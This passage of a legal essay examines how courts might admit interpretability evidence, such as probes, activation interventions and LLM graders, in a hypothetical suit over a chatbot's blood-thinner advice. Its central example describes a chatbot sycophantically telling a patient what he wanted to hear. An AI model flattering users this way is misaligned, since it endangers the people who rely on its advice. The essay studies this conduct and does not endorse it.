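A judge does not add up these factors, and *Kumho Tire* allows considerable leeway over which ones to use. Appeals courts reverse a decision to admit or exclude an expert only for abuse of discretion, so two judges could rule in opposite ways on the same intervention and both be upheld. Dellefave expects no landmark ruling of the kind that settled DNA analysis, because AI systems differ too much from one another.

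### The analytical gap

An expert can use a reliable method and still draw a conclusion that it doesn't support. The leading case is *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which a man with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. In one of the studies his experts relied on, infant mice exposed to PCBs had developed a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. Two found no statistically significant link, one didn't mention PCBs, and the last covered people who had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court found an "analytical gap" between this evidence and the experts' conclusion, and the experts' say-so was not enough to connect the two. Justice Stevens dissented from this part of the ruling because he thought the experts could properly rely on the studies taken together.

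Interpretability studies can be as far removed from the facts of a case as the infant mouse studies were in *Joiner*. An expert might cite a circuit in GPT-2 small, the arithmetic example in which Claude worked backwards from a user's answer, and a persona vector for sycophancy in an open model. If she then concluded that sycophancy caused this company's chatbot to give this advice, she would repeat the mistake the experts made in *Joiner*. Justice Stevens might have let the studies support one another, but he was in the minority.

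The intervention closes most of that gap, since she performed it on the company's model and the man's conversation. A smaller gap remains because her name for what she changed may not be accurate. The most dangerous question she will face is probably "What did you remove, apart from a list of numbers that you named yourself?" She can answer with the results of her controls, especially that the edited model still agrees with patients who are right.

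Courts also consider whether an expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations. If the man used an obscure brand name and the expert never checked whether the model recognised it, the judge has good reason to exclude her causal opinion even if her arithmetic is correct. Under *Kumho Tire*, an expert must also be as rigorous in court as in her ordinary work. The Court noted that nobody had argued the tyre expert would have reported the same conclusion to his former employer, Michelin, on the same grounds. The company can ask an interpretability researcher whether she would publish her conclusion on the evidence she has given the court.

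The three opinions pass Rule 702(d) under different conditions. The opinion based on the probe passes if the expert says only that a classifier could extract the information, but not if she says the model weighed the danger. The opinion based on the intervention passes if she reports the change in the rate and her controls support the name she gives the tendency. The opinion about the model's disposition passes for medicines like those she tested. If she adds that one internal pattern explains all the bad advice, but suppressing that pattern worked only in conversations about blood thinners, the judge should strike that claim.

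### Unfair prejudice and the choice of words

Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude even reliable testimony if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Dellefave notes that jurors tend to believe whatever a computer produces, but he thinks changing attitudes to science make their reaction hard to predict. The risk is greatest for the probe, because many jurors who hear that the danger was "in the model's mind" will picture a person who knew and kept quiet, and cross-examination about coefficients is unlikely to change that.

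Judges can also admit an opinion but restrict how the witness expresses it. In *United States v. Glynn* (2008), a federal judge in New York let a ballistics examiner say that a bullet "more likely than not" came from a particular gun, but did not let him claim certainty. Similarly, a judge might let a witness testifying about the intervention say "changing this pattern lowered the rate from 70% to 20% in this conversation", but not "the company's training caused this advice". A witness testifying about the disposition might be allowed to give the rate and the range of conversations, but not to use the word "sycophantic". Some courts also tell judges not to call any witness an "expert" in front of the jury, because jurors might take the word as an endorsement.

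Restricting an expert's wording prevents overstatement, but it doesn't make an unreliable method reliable. If the probe only detects the names of dangerous drugs, "consistent with recognising a risk" is no more reliable than "knew". A judge who doubts the method should exclude the opinion rather than restrict its wording.

### Brain scans, throttle software and a breath tester

No reported case matches this one, so the lawyers will argue from rulings about other machines. The company will start with *United States v. Semrau* (2012). Dr. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of health care fraud, wanted to prove his good faith with a brain scan meant to detect lies. His witness, Dr. Steven Laken, ran a business that sold such scans. The first two scans suggested that Semrau was truthful about one billing practice and deceptive about another. Laken blamed the second result on fatigue and scanned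 him again about that practice. The new scan suggested that he was truthful.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion of Laken's testimony. He had tested his method and published on it, but nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, and he seemed to have broken his own protocol by repeating the scan. He could not say whether any particular answer was truthful, only that Semrau's answers were truthful overall. The court also relied on Rule 403, partly because Semrau had taken the test without telling the prosecutors and so had little to lose from a bad result.

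*Semrau* is a serious problem for the probe reading, and a worse one for a deception probe. An expert whose probe works on role-play but whose threshold fails on lies a model was trained to tell is in much the same position as Laken. If she also tried several layers and reported the best, the company can compare that to the third scan.

The analogy fails because researchers can change one pattern inside a model and have it answer the same question 1,000 times, while Laken could only observe Semrau's brain. Researchers can also plant a known trait in a model and check whether a method finds it. Laken's testimony was also about whether to believe a defendant, which jurors usually decide for themselves, whereas the chatbot isn't a witness. However, Laken's subjects all had human brains, while an error rate measured on one model may be little help to a judge assessing another.

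The family will prefer *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013). A 2005 Camry sped out of control on an Oklahoma highway exit, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer, had studied Toyota's source code in a secure room. He told the jury that a small corruption of the computer's memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safety checks might not catch it. He could not identify the corruption that had caused this crash, because it would have left no trace, but he concluded that the software was more likely than not to blame. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jurors could consider punitive damages.

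Barr's argument relied partly on tests in which engineers stopped software tasks in real cars and watched what happened. Those tests are the closest equivalent in an earlier trial to changing a model's activations. The family's expert has one advantage over Barr, which is a record of the event. If the company kept the model and its inputs, she can recompute every activation behind the reply.

But Barr was examining code that people had written for stated purposes, and he could compare it with published rules for writing safe software. Nobody wrote the chatbot's weights line by line, and no such rules exist for them. Everyone agrees on what has happened when a throttle stays open, but the experts will argue over whether a pattern is "agreement". In *Bookout*, a state judge let a jury hear this kind of reasoning, though that decision doesn't bind a federal judge applying Rule 702.

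In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court considered whether prosecutors could use results from the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine. It appointed a retired judge to hear the evidence, and software firms on both sides examined the source code. The defence's firm reported thousands of possible faults. The court still found the machine reliable enough, subject to conditions. One was to correct a programming error that could distort the result when a driver gave a third breath sample.

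*Chun* gives a judge an example of a middle option between full admission and exclusion. It also shows that untidy internals matter only if they change the output, a point the company will make about any alarming feature the expert finds. However, a technician can check a breath tester against a sample with a known alcohol content. The nearest equivalent for an interpretability method is to test it on a model with a planted trait, and planted traits may not resemble natural ones. The New Jersey court was also deciding whether to trust a machine's result as evidence, which is a different problem from explaining why a machine produced a result that everyone agrees was bad.

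### Evidence about AI and evidence produced by AI

The chatbot's advice to the man is part of the events in the case. The family offers it to show what he read, and nobody claims the advice was medically sound. The expert's explanation of how the model produced that advice is evidence about AI. If the daughter asked another chatbot which side was right and read its answer to the jury, that answer would be evidence produced by AI.

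#### Proposed Rule 707

Harris (2026), in *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, quotes the version of Rule 707 released for public comment. That version covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered "without an expert witness" and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had testified to it. Such evidence was admissible only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments.

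It would have applied if a paralegal had fed the man's conversation to an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and the family had offered the printed answer without anyone to defend it. It would not have applied to the family's expert, who has to meet Rule 702 anyway.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (agenda book, 2026). According to its May report, a few commentators saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It also requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced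 the evidence, unless exceptional circumstances justify other proof.

The committee did not send the redraft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version would need more than three years to take effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee had scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. An undated report, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. A lawyer should therefore treat Rule 707 as a stalled draft that the committee has not formally abandoned.

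The draft's explanatory note is still useful to the family's expert. It recommends asking whether anyone has validated a system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators can access it. A judge could ask both questions about any model the expert used as a tool.

#### Excluding what nobody can explain

DeVito and Jurs would go much further and sort machine evidence into three tiers. Courts would admit results from transparent systems, such as the chemical analysis of drugs, without new barriers. They would admit results from secret but explainable programs, such as DNA software, only after disclosure of the code and data. They would exclude results from inherently opaque systems, which include many neural networks. DeVito and Jurs compare such a system to a witness who can't explain her steps or reasons and says only that nobody has ever found her wrong. No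 judge would let her testify, so they see no reason to admit software results defended in the same way.

Under the committee's more lenient draft note, a court should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but an expert can overcome that presumption by showing how developers trained the system and proving that its error rate is low. This seems the better rule for civil cases, because a good validation study can show that a method works before anyone knows why. But DeVito and Jurs have reason to be suspicious of such studies. Courts admitted hair comparison for decades before anyone properly examined its foundations, and judges have often accepted DNA software based on its developers' own tests.

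The proposal would not exclude the family's expert merely because the chatbot is opaque, since she isn't asking anyone to trust the chatbot, but it would affect her tools. Activation oracles and the models that turn activations into sentences are themselves neural networks, so a judge would probably exclude their answers. A simple probe is a formula she can write on a whiteboard, but its inputs come from a network that nobody fully understands, so the company could argue about which tier the probe belongs in.

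#### Treating a chatbot's statement as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rule instead. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his abstract. He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a person had told the officer this, it would usually be hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and apply the existing framework for deciding which hearsay statements to admit anyway.

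In the blood-thinner case, his proposal would affect the chatbot's "admission" to the daughter that it had told her father what he wanted to hear, because the family would offer that statement to prove that it was true. The original advice would still be admitted, since the family would offer it to show its effect on the father. But the hearsay rules exempt many statements by an opposing party's agents, so the family would argue that the chatbot was speaking for the company. If that argument succeeded, the jury could hear an explanation that may be worthless, unless the judge excluded it under Rule 403.

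The Advisory Committee was sceptical of this route because hearsay law's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. One advantage of human testimony over a printout is that lawyers can cross-examine the family's expert.

### The Mosaic dispute

The challenge to the memorisation expert in the Mosaic copyright litigation involves both kinds of evidence. His opinion is that an AI model has memorised authors' works and styles, and he reached it partly by using AI output. Mealey's August report calls his method "LLM-as-judge", meaning that one language model grades the outputs of another. Rule 702 also covers his use of the grading model.

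If the defendants are right that the expert parroted ChatGPT, his testimony would fail the reliability rules. An expert who asks a chatbot whether a model memorised a book, and repeats the answer, has no method of his own to defend. If he instead had the grader compare thousands of outputs with the original books under written instructions, the judge can test that method like any other. The judge would mainly need to know how often the grader agrees with careful human readers.

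The family's expert would face the same question if a second model counted the endorsements in her experiments. Suppose doctors check a sample and find that the grader catches 90% of real endorsements but also wrongly counts 5% of safe replies. If $m$ is the rate it reports, the true rate is

$$t = \frac{m - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05}$$

If the grader reports a rate of 55%, the true rate is about 59%, so its errors make little difference. But if it reports 6% for a safer alternative model, the true rate is only about 1.2%, and most of the endorsements it counted are false positives. The correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors on both models, which the doctors should check.

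The proposed class called the standard for admitting its expert a "low bar". That wording is risky after the 2023 amendment, which wrote the proponent's burden into Rule 702. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee proposed writing the same burden into Rule 104(a), which covers preliminary questions about evidence in general. The opinion about styles may also fit the case poorly, because copyright protects what an author wrote, not style as such. Web searches in December 2026 found no ruling on the challenge.

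### *Frye* states, England and Germany

DeVito and Jurs list California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington among the states whose high courts have kept the *Frye* test. In those states, lawyers will argue over how to define the technique. A broad definition, such as "testing software by changing its internal values", would pass easily, but a narrow one, such as "finding a sycophancy direction in a commercial language model", probably would not. The disposition opinion might avoid the test altogether, because *Frye* applies to novel science and running a product many times and counting failures is not novel.

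A *Frye* court can also be lenient once scientists accept a technique. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court accepted the DNA program TrueAllele based on validation studies, without requiring disclosure of its source code. The New Jersey court in *Pickett* had required disclosure a year earlier.

English civil courts exclude much less expert evidence for unreliability, mainly because a judge nearly always decides the case without a jury. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules limits expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires, and a party needs the court's permission to use it. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever pays her. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish appeal that English judges also follow, the UK Supreme Court considered whether a reliable body of knowledge supported the expert's evidence. An English judge might still admit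 the probe reading but give it little weight.

English procedure has a practical advantage for this field because the court can order the experts to meet and write down where they agree, where they disagree and why. Two interpretability experts could use that meeting to agree on a list of reasonable analyses before running them. The court can also appoint a single joint expert. This costs less, but the main risk is the same as with a neutral expert in the US: the choice of expert may decide the answer.

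In Germany, the court normally selects the expert and can direct her work. The judges then weigh her report freely with the rest of the evidence, and there is no close equivalent of a *Daubert* hearing beforehand. A party can file a report from its own expert, which the court treats as part of that party's argument, but the court must address any serious conflict between that report and its own expert's. The most important dispute may therefore be over whether the court should appoint an expert at all, a dispute Suno lost in Munich. A German family would need to make a specific claim about the model and support it with test results.

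European regulation could influence these disputes without creating a rule of admissibility. In *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, Afroze compares *Daubert* with the EU's AI Act and prefers the Act because it requires documentation before a dispute arises. She proposes that courts presume AI forensic evidence inadmissible if the system lacks the technical documentation the Act requires, though the Act itself contains no such rule. She has police tools such as facial recognition in mind, but her warning about versions also applies to chatbots. If researchers validated a method on one version and the defendant used another, the court can't assume that the published results carry over.
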